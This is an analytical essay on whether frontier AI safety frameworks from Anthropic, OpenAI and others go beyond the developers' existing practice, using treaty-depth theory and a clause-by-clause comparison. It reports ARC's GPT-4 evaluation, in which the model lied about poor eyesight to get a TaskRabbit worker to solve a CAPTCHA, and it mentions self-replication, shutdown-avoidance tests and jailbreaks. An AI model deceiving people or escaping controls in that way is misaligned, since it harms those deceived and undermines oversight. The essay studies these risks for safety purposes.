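# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks go beyond developers' existing practice

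## What it means for a safety framework to go beyond existing practice

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 these companies and several others have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities of their models to tests, safeguards and decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks more loosely, as documents in which companies explain how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

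Frameworks deal with a small set of severe dangers, most commonly AI that helps with biological weapons, helps with cyberattacks, or automates AI research. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers, a limit on who may use it, or protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model.

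Developers write their own safety frameworks, and for the most part they began doing so voluntarily. A company could write down what it was already doing, call the result a framework, and keep every promise in it without changing anything. Another company could use the same format to commit to expensive work that it would otherwise have skipped. The two documents might look much alike, so telling them apart requires some definitions.

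### The parts of a framework

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, proposed such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, gives the number as "more than a dozen".

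Most frameworks center on an if-then rule. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a specified level of dangerous ability, then the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, rates a model "high" for weapons risk if it meaningfully helps someone with medium skill, such as a science degree, make and deliver a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer first checks whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and checks whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it.

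By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. Those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not, so they are borderline cases under the definition used here. All twelve include safeguards on how the developer releases a model, and eleven include measures to protect the model's weights.

An if-then commitment is only as reliable as the tests used to tell whether its condition has been met. Nine frameworks state when or how often the developer will test. Seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, because a test that fails to do so can make a dangerous model look harmless.

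The next component is a rule for when a model has crossed a threshold and the safeguards are not ready. Nine frameworks set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Under its framework, Meta will stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk.

All twelve also cover internal governance, meaning who decides, who checks the decision, and whether a board or an outside party has any oversight. They all provide for their own revision, so each company can rewrite the text that binds it.

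Some groups grade these frameworks for quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria each. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority over decisions. Such grades measure a text against an ideal rather than against what the company would have done anyway. The vagueness that the graders criticize also makes the second comparison harder, because it is unclear what a vague text requires.

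### Three yardsticks

To say that a framework goes beyond something, one has to name the something. There are three reasonable choices.

Existing practice is what the developer was already doing when it adopted the framework or a new version of it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier index, reports that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework. Such a summary does not go beyond existing practice, however good the practices are.

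Whether a framework goes beyond existing practice depends on the date of the practice it is compared with. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. A safeguard that was new under an early version may be years old by the time of a later one. Comparing only the latest version with the company's practice the day before would count that safeguard as existing practice, even if the company built it because of an earlier version.

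Planned practice is what the developer had already scheduled or publicly promised by that date but was not yet doing. Suppose a company orders a new security system in March for delivery in September, and in June publishes a framework that requires the system. The framework goes beyond the company's existing practice but not its plans. Comparing a framework with plans is a stricter test, but it doesn't count the effect of turning a shaky plan into a firm one, which matters because plans slip and budgets change.

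The counterfactual is what the developer would have done over the same period without the framework. This is the comparison that matters for safety. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so existing and planned practice are useful mainly as evidence for estimating it.

The added effect of a framework follows from the counterfactual:

added effect at time *t* = safeguards in place at *t* with the framework − safeguards in place at *t* without it

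The date of the comparison matters because what a framework adds can change from month to month. If the developer would eventually have adopted a safeguard anyway, that safeguard counts as an addition only until the date when the developer would have adopted it. A framework could also, at least in principle, make a developer's practice worse. The developer might treat the framework's list of safeguards as the most it needs to do, and drop a useful measure because it isn't on the list.

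### Depth

Political scientists debated the same problem about treaties in the 1990s. Some had found that states generally comply with their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply so well because most treaties require so little of them. They argued that what matters is a treaty's depth, the extent to which it "requires states to depart from what they would have ...".

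The definition also applies to frameworks if "state" is replaced with "developer". Depth depends only on what the text prescribes, so a very deep framework has no added effect if the developer ignores it. Downs and colleagues make the same distinction for treaties, noting that the depth a treaty achieves may differ considerably from the depth it prescribes.

They illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts about the same low number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have probably switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their treaties, so a clean compliance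 record may show only that the treaty was easy to comply with. If anything, the problem is worse for frameworks, because states have to agree on a treaty with other governments, whereas a developer sets its own commitments.

Because the counterfactual can't be observed, Downs and colleagues suggest approximating it roughly with either the situation when the parties signed or the trend up to that point. These measures are similar to existing and planned practice. By them, several famous agreements look shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers, but the United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. The second agreement cut launchers and bombers but still allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, about what the two sides had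 been planning.

Their environmental case is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They quote James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that the treaty codified cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they add that most of the cuts came before ratification. This timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because producers who see a treaty coming may cut early in response to it. Similarly, a safeguard that a developer installs while drafting a framework counts as existing practice on publication day, even though the framework may be the reason for it.

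The stand-ins can also overstate how far an agreement goes beyond what would have happened anyway. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent, which is deep by either measure. But the earlier trend in Soviet weapons came from a political system that no longer existed, so Downs and colleagues doubt that it is a fair guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaty. Similarly, an AI company whose new model can suddenly do much more harm would probably add some safeguards even without a policy.

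They also predict which agreements will survive. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each gains from the deal but gains more by cheating while the other complies, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit as the cuts get deeper. A cut of 5 percent holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. A company that writes its own policy has no treaty partner to punish it, so these numbers don't transfer. But I think part of the logic plausibly applies to any promise that puts its author at a disadvantage to competitors. The greater the disadvantage, the stronger the temptation to break or rewrite the promise, and the more outside pressure is needed to keep it in place.

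### Legal form and compliance

A commitment can be binding without being demanding. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats whether an agreement is legally binding and how much it demands as separate dimensions. Whether or not it is binding, an agreement may call for deep changes in policy, ask for little, or formalize what states already do.

A commitment can be legally binding without adding to what the parties already planned. Raustiala quotes a White House fact sheet on a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia, which announced a legally binding treaty that "codifies the deep reductions" the two presidents had already announced. Measured against those plans, the treaty added nothing. The Basel Accord on bank capital, by contrast, was not legally binding. The committee that drafted it stated that its conclusions never had legal force and were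 never meant to, but countries put the accord into practice anyway.

Most measures for managing AI risk are still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have started to make some of them legal duties. For example, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Such a law makes the framework legally binding, but whether it also changes the depth of the developer's commitments depends on what the framework must contain.

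Compliance is also separate from going beyond existing practice. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and points out that a rule that matches current practice produces it automatically. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas had little effect on the catch. Compliance was nearly perfect, except by the Soviet Union, which later evidence suggests was falsifying its figures.

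Negotiating parties know that a standard is easier to meet when it matches what they already do. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer 2014) describes talks on air pollution in which the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed. A standard that counted emission cuts from the date of the talks would have been harder for the country to meet, because it had already made the cheap cuts. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a framework that defines good security as the security the developer has just finished building.

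Meyer's main point, however, is that poor compliance doesn't prove a rule has failed, any more than good compliance proves it works. Human rights treaties, for example, may push governments to improve even when those governments don't fully comply. Similarly, a developer that misses an ambitious target may have changed its practice more than one that meets an easy target. A missed commitment still deserves attention, but it is a poor measure of what the framework changed.

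### Ten safeguards

For example, a hypothetical developer might publish a framework that lists ten safeguards. Six are already in use, two are scheduled to start in three months, and two are new and start immediately. The new ones are a rule that two staff members must approve every access to the model's weights, and tests by outside biologists before each release.

The framework includes four safeguards that the developer was not already using, but the developer had already planned two of them. Critics have a fair case so far that the framework is mostly codification (writing existing practice into a rule).

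Suppose that without the framework, the company never adopts the approval rule. It still arranges the outside tests, but a year later, because large customers start to demand them. After four months, a manager saves money by cutting one of the six safeguards already in use, a bounty for outsiders who find ways around the model's filters. With the framework, the bounty survives because the manager would have to explain why the company was abandoning something on its published list. The two scheduled safeguards arrive on time either way.

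| Months after publication | In place with the framework | In place without it | Added effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 18 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The framework therefore adds one new safeguard (the approval rule), keeps one that would otherwise have been dropped (the bounty), and brings a third (the outside tests) forward by a year. After 18 months, it is responsible for two safeguards, the approval rule and the bounty. The comparison with plans also gave two, but this is a coincidence, because that comparison counted the approval rule and the outside tests. The outside tests would have existed by month 18 without the framework, while the bounty looked like pure codification on the day of publication.

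Over two years, the framework is responsible for 24 months of the approval rule, 20 months of the bounty and 12 months of outside tests, a total of 56 safeguard-months. The comparison with existing practice would have given 90, a large overstatement, and the comparison with plans would have given 48, a slight understatement. With other assumptions, the errors could easily change size or direction. For instance, if the manager had never wanted to cut the bounty, the true figure would have been 36, and the comparison with plans would also have overstated the effect.

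Compliance wouldn't show how much a framework adds to existing practice either. If the developer never arranges the outside tests, it has broken its own policy, but it still has the approval rule and the bounty because of the framework. A rival that listed only safeguards it was certain to keep anyway would comply fully, even though its framework added nothing.

The sum simplifies real cases. It counts all safeguards equally, although one good filter may matter more than several minor rules, and it doesn't count changes that make an existing safeguard stricter. It also covers only one developer, so it omits spillover, the effect of one company's framework on how other companies behave.

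The framework's effect is also hard to judge from the public record. An outsider would see two new safeguards appear soon after the framework and would probably credit it with both in full. They would also see that the bounty ran both before and after publication, and would have no reason to suspect that the framework had anything to do with it.

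## Developers' practice in 2023 and Anthropic's first policy

What the first framework added depends on what developers were already doing when it came out. The best-documented case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy.

### Testing before there were frameworks

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outside experts for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on risks and safeguards released with the model, more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, law and healthcare. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, partly because it worried about a race between developers. This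 is OpenAI's own account of its precautions, but the system card also includes results unfavourable to the company.

Some red-teamers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But the red-teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were vague or wrong. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon. Security experts found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning them into working attacks.

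The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring people through the website TaskRabbit. In one exchange, the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it had poor eyesight and so persuaded the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. But overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating on its own.

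ARC's tests had two large gaps. ARC couldn't fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks, and it never tested the final version, which had a longer memory for text and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to close both gaps before anyone could reliably judge the launched version, but it released the model before ARC had done so. OpenAI also didn't wait another six months, although forecasters it had consulted predicted that doing so would reduce the pressure on developers to race.

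Neither decision broke a rule, because OpenAI had no rule about what to do with such results. It described the launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses and learning from deployment. To make GPT-4 safer, it had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to catch misuse. By its own measure, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests that OpenAI didn't allow. Some users could still get around the refusals.

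Anthropic was doing similar work but published less about it. Before publishing its policy, it tested a model similar to Claude 2, its best model at the time, for dangerous biological capabilities, and it worked with ARC on tests of autonomy. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) reported that the model was strictly below ASL-3, the first level at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, on both sets of tests, but it gave no scores. It published the threshold and the result in the same document, so outsiders could not see the threshold before the result.

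By the summer of 2023, leading developers were using outside red-teamers, testing for a few catastrophic abilities, training models to refuse harmful requests, and publishing some of their findings. But no developer had written down a capability threshold, listed the safeguards a model past that threshold would need, and promised to stop if those safeguards weren't ready.

OpenAI had one conditional promise to stop. Its Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. Because the promise depends on a competitor's progress, an alarming result in OpenAI's own tests would not trigger it.

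### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Some of the commitments had little to do with catastrophic risks, such as marking AI-generated images and using AI to address social problems. Others dealt with much of what frameworks would later address. The companies promised to red-team their models for weapons risks, cyberattacks and the ability to self-replicate. They also promised to limit access to model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs, watch for insider threats, and store the weights securely.

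The commitments did not specify what a company had to do if testing revealed a danger. A company that discovered its new model could help someone make a nerve agent would have kept its red-teaming promise just by running the test.

The July text also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it covered none of the seven companies' released products when they signed. The commitments were therefore planned practice, even where a company was already doing the same things. The September text changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

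Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, give good reason not to assume that companies were doing by September everything they had promised in July. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and scored all 16 companies on each one. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. The team stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, about 17 months after the first companies signed.

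The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13. The results on the commitments closest to the later frameworks were as follows.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% |
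| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% | 71% |

The two figures for weight security come from an inconsistency in the paper. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, but their detailed scores give it full marks. The average is 17 percent if Palantir scored zero and 23 percent if it scored 100. Either way, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments.

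The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and there are decent reasons not to reveal how model weights are protected. A company's conduct could be better than its score or, if its documents overstate what it does, worse. Even so, most of the companies had made a public promise on weight security and, well over a year later, had published nothing to show that they had kept it.

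High scores also need careful interpretation, because they don't show whether a company changed its behaviour in response to the commitments. The July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic may have scored well largely because the White House had asked for things they already did. The researchers recommend that companies report on their progress, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed what they did.

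Across the five commitments in the table, Anthropic failed only the indicator on limiting access to weights to staff who need it. Anthropic had promised to do this in July 2023 and repeated the promise in its policy that September. It may well have been keeping the promise, but it had not shown the public that it was.

### How version 1.0 worked

Anthropic modeled the structure of its policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for obviously harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2 and, Anthropic believed, the other leading models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could seriously raise the risk of a catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

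A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. One was to substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed. Anthropic was still developing the tests for this and gave no pass mark. The other was to show early signs of being able to replicate on its own. The policy defined this threshold much more exactly. It listed five sample tasks, such as planting a hidden behaviour in another language model, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, which means three of the five.

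Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much computing power has gone into a model, adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the level Anthropic was worried about. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them at one check could then grow fourfold by the next and still need another 1.5-fold increase to reach that level. The calculation relies on dangerous abilities growing fairly smoothly with compute, which nobody could guarantee.

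If a model triggered a test and the ASL-3 security was ready, training could continue. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it had to wait until the security was in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

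### Sorting the clauses

Anthropic acknowledged that little of this would be noticeable at first, writing that the commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude" and that it had already promised many of the ASL-2 measures. In the announcement, it said that ASL-2 represented "our current safety and security standards" and overlapped significantly with the White House commitments. But in the policy, it called the ASL-3 requirements on security and release "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

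Those descriptions hold up fairly well against the individual clauses.

| Clause of version 1.0 | Status in September 2023 | When it applied | Reason for the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards, rules of use, a way to report harmful outputs | In use | At once | All three existed for Claude 2 |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | In use | At once | Part of Anthropic's "current standards" |
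| Classifiers for harmful prompts and answers | In use | At once | Already running on Claude |
| Restricted access to weights, insider-threat programme, secure storage | Already promised | At once | White House, July 2023 |
| Publishing test results where possible | Already promised | At once | White House, July 2023 |
| Sharing incidents and weaknesses with other developers | Already promised | From ASL-3 | White House, July 2023 |
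| Written thresholds for ASL-3 | New | At once | No developer had any |
| Tests for warning signs at fixed intervals | New | At once | Earlier tests had no fixed schedule |
| An officer for the policy, quarterly reports, board approval of changes | New | At once | Set up to run the policy |
| Finances that could support a pause | New | At once | Not in the White House commitments |
| Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | New, work begun | Before training an ASL-3 model | Goes beyond the July promise |
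| Need-to-know access to training methods | New, work begun | Before training an ASL-3 model | The July promise covered weights |
| A definition of ASL-4 | New | Before training an ASL-3 model | No earlier equivalent |
| No release unless expert red-teamers fail to get dangerous help | New | Before releasing an ASL-3 model | The July promise was to test |
| Misuse detection and 30 days of records, including for internal use | New | From ASL-3 | Stricter than the existing classifiers |
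| A pause in training if safeguards are late | New | When a test goes off | No earlier equivalent |

Someone else might divide the text differently, and a few of the labels are debatable. The fourth row is the hardest to label. If Anthropic's announcement was accurate, its protections for weights were already in use, and "already promised" understates them. But Wang and colleagues could not find full evidence for this row by the end of 2024, so the cautious label seems right.

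By this division, six of the sixteen clauses codified existing practice or repeated an earlier promise, and ten were new. Only four of the new clauses applied immediately. They set thresholds and a testing schedule, created an internal chain of responsibility, and required Anthropic to plan its finances for a pause, but they added no new safeguards to Claude. The new safeguards, and the duty to pause if they were late, would apply only once there was a more dangerous model.

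A small change of wording made the release clause in Anthropic's policy much stricter than the one in the White House text. The White House text required companies to test their models, and Anthropic's policy also required ASL-3 models to pass. Anthropic emphasized this difference in its announcement. It expected that, for a model to pass, world-class experts would have to spend at least many dozens of hours per subject trying to get seriously dangerous help from it, and all fail.

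The testing rules also required more than OpenAI had done in March. Anthropic had to use the best methods known for drawing out a model's abilities, including fine-tuning, which ARC could not do with GPT-4. A developer following these rules could not have launched a model based on preliminary tests of an earlier version.

### The 2023 dispute

The policy drew criticism within weeks, much of it from people who were unusually worried about AI. One group compared it with risk management in industries such as nuclear power, where an operator starts from an acceptable probability of disaster and has to show that its plant stays below it. Version 1.0 gives no such probability. It describes an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to survive in the wild on its own, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Anthropic had also chosen the safeguards for ASL-3 before it finished assessing how dangerous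 such a model would be.

These critics also disliked the emergency clause. It allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless scaling. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. The critics worried that every AI company believes it is more responsible than its rivals and so could find a reason to use such a clause.

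Most of this criticism describes the text correctly, but it is weaker as an argument that the policy changed nothing. A company can fall well short of the nuclear industry and still be doing more than it did the month before, and a rough threshold is more than none. The missing numbers do matter, because if nobody knows what "unlikely" requires, Anthropic could build whatever security it had already planned and then declare the standard met.

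Other critics argued that the policy did not really limit scaling, which bears more directly on whether it added to existing practice. They said a pause would end as soon as the ASL-3 security was ready, and Anthropic could finish that engineering work whenever it chose to spend the money. Nothing the model did could rule out further training, because the conditions that might have done so belonged to ASL-4, and Anthropic had only promised to write those later.

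The clauses largely support this criticism for training. The duty to pause set a deadline, since a company had to stop training if a model triggered the capability tests before the required security was in place. This would not affect a company that was already going to finish in time, but one running late would have to hurry, pause or break its commitment. The deadline therefore had some force, but how much depended on a schedule that outsiders couldn't see. The criticism doesn't hold for release, because whether an ASL-3 model could be sold depended on what experts could get it to do, which no amount of spending on security would change. Some of the same critics accepted that the release rules were meaningful but thought that most of the danger would come earlier, during training.

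The idea's main defenders were the people who had developed it. ARC Evals, the testing team at ARC that later became METR, argued that good policies of this type would greatly reduce risk compared with "business as usual". Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) stressed that such a policy commits a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep scaling. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, thought Anthropic's policy reduced risk by creating urgency around important safeguards, and by making a pause more likely if Anthropic couldn't build them fast enough. He was describing a forcing function, a public target that makes an organisation work harder because missing it would be damaging or embarrassing. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic employee, called the approach "evaluation-gated scaling".

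None of them was a neutral judge. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on the policy. METR credits Christiano with much of the thinking behind the approach and thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing. Karnofsky spent months trying to get developers to adopt these policies. He discloses in *We're not ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

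They did not oversell the policy as much as those ties might suggest. Christiano called its tests "extremely rough and preliminary", said that outsiders would need proper audits before they could trust Anthropic's security, and wanted independent oversight of changes to the text. ARC Evals toned down its claims after readers complained. In September it wrote that adopting a policy should be a reliable signal that a developer "will in fact identify" when scaling becomes too dangerous, wording preserved in *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. In October it wrote instead that adoption should "ideally" signal how likely the developer is to do so. METR also added a warning that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

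The defenders were right that the policy's new content lay in its conditional clauses, which were the most demanding. Their case was therefore a forecast. In September 2023 nobody could point to a safeguard on Claude that existed because of the policy. The forecast would come true only if a model reached the threshold and Anthropic then did more than it would have done without a policy. The months of work on GPT-4 suggest that a leading developer takes more care with a stronger model even when no document requires it, but also that such care has limits when a launch is near.

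Anthropic wrote that it had "already started implementing" the ASL-3 security measures when the policy came out. This doesn't show whether the policy changed Anthropic's practice either, because the policy may have prompted the work, or the work may have been under way regardless and added to the policy later.

A commenter on the ARC Evals post praised conditional commitments because even people who think the risk is small should be able to accept them. This helps get companies to sign, but it also makes a signature less informative. A company that doubts its models will soon be dangerous gives up very little by promising to pause when they are, and the promise only becomes burdensome as its models approach the threshold.

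Models did come close to the threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently put stronger safeguards on new models because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models might help with biological weapons. Anthropic removed the duty to pause from its policy in 2026.

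## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first framework on December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic. It had already announced the plan in a statement for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November, promising "a spectrum of actions to protect against catastrophic outcomes" and a new team, called Preparedness, to lead the work. OpenAI had therefore planned the team and some kind of framework before December, but it first set specific limits in the framework itself.

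### The 2023 beta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is fairly easy to compare with the company's practice for GPT-4 because it lists the existing measures: system cards, red-teaming, refusals and monitoring for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). OpenAI added three "safety baselines" to these, one each for security, release and further development.

The baselines depended on whether OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would rate each category before and after safeguards. If a model rated high before safeguards, OpenAI had to harden its security against theft. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

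OpenAI had no such limits for GPT-4. The beta also set a higher standard for testing than ARC's tests of GPT-4 had met. OpenAI would run tests before, during and after training, including after every doubling of effective compute, and on versions of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. On paper, this schedule was tighter than Anthropic's, which called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

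The beta also created new internal roles. The Preparedness team would report monthly to a new Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The group could only make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, with or without the group's participation, and the board could overrule those decisions.

For a long time the baselines had little effect. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If so, no model in those areas had triggered a baseline in 16 months, and any added effect came from the testing and the internal roles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which held one of those roles, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says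 the team remains.

### The 2025 version

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on April 15, 2025. OpenAI now tracked a danger only if it met five criteria: the harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, not possible with the tools available around 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

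| Category in the beta | Status in Version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication research only |
| Persuasion | Dropped |

OpenAI studies the dangers in its research categories but sets no thresholds for them. It dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risk did not fit its criteria and that much of it needed societal solutions. The beta version had used a high rating for persuasion as its first worked example. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the need for wider solutions does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

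OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, which it said had not been involved in running the framework. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability opens a route with no precedent.

| Category | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
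| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks from a goal alone |
| Self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

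Misalignment here means the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. For all three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in April 2025, but it said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

Some of the revisions loosened the framework. In the beta, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations, whereas Version 2 provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and a tester is available. OpenAI also dropped the test after every doubling of compute. Other revisions tightened the framework. In the beta, one way for a model to receive a critical cybersecurity rating was to be able to exploit flaws "across all software projects". In Version 2, the threshold is "many hardened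 real-world critical systems", which a model would reach sooner.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company but objected that the safeguard sections don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is largely right about safeguards on a model's use. OpenAI lists examples, such as refusals, monitoring and access for trusted users, and suggests ways to test them, but it sets no threshold for passing them and warns readers not to treat the examples as a checklist. The security section is firmer because it requires a list of practices for High models, although many of them, such as multi-factor authentication and patching software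 promptly, are ordinary corporate security.

### The adjustment clause

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in an area where it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

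These conditions are real constraints, especially the public acknowledgment, but they get easier to meet as the competitor gets more careless. A company that releases a dangerous model with no safeguards has already raised the risk, so a second such model adds less, and almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The clause therefore relieves OpenAI of part of its commitment when keeping it would lose it the most business. Downs and colleagues' argument about treaties suggests that this is also when a company would be most tempted to break or rewrite the commitment, so an open adjustment under stated conditions may be better than a quiet one.

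Under a less noticeable provision, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This similarly lets OpenAI take a rival's release into account, but without announcing any adjustment.

### The version in force in late 2026

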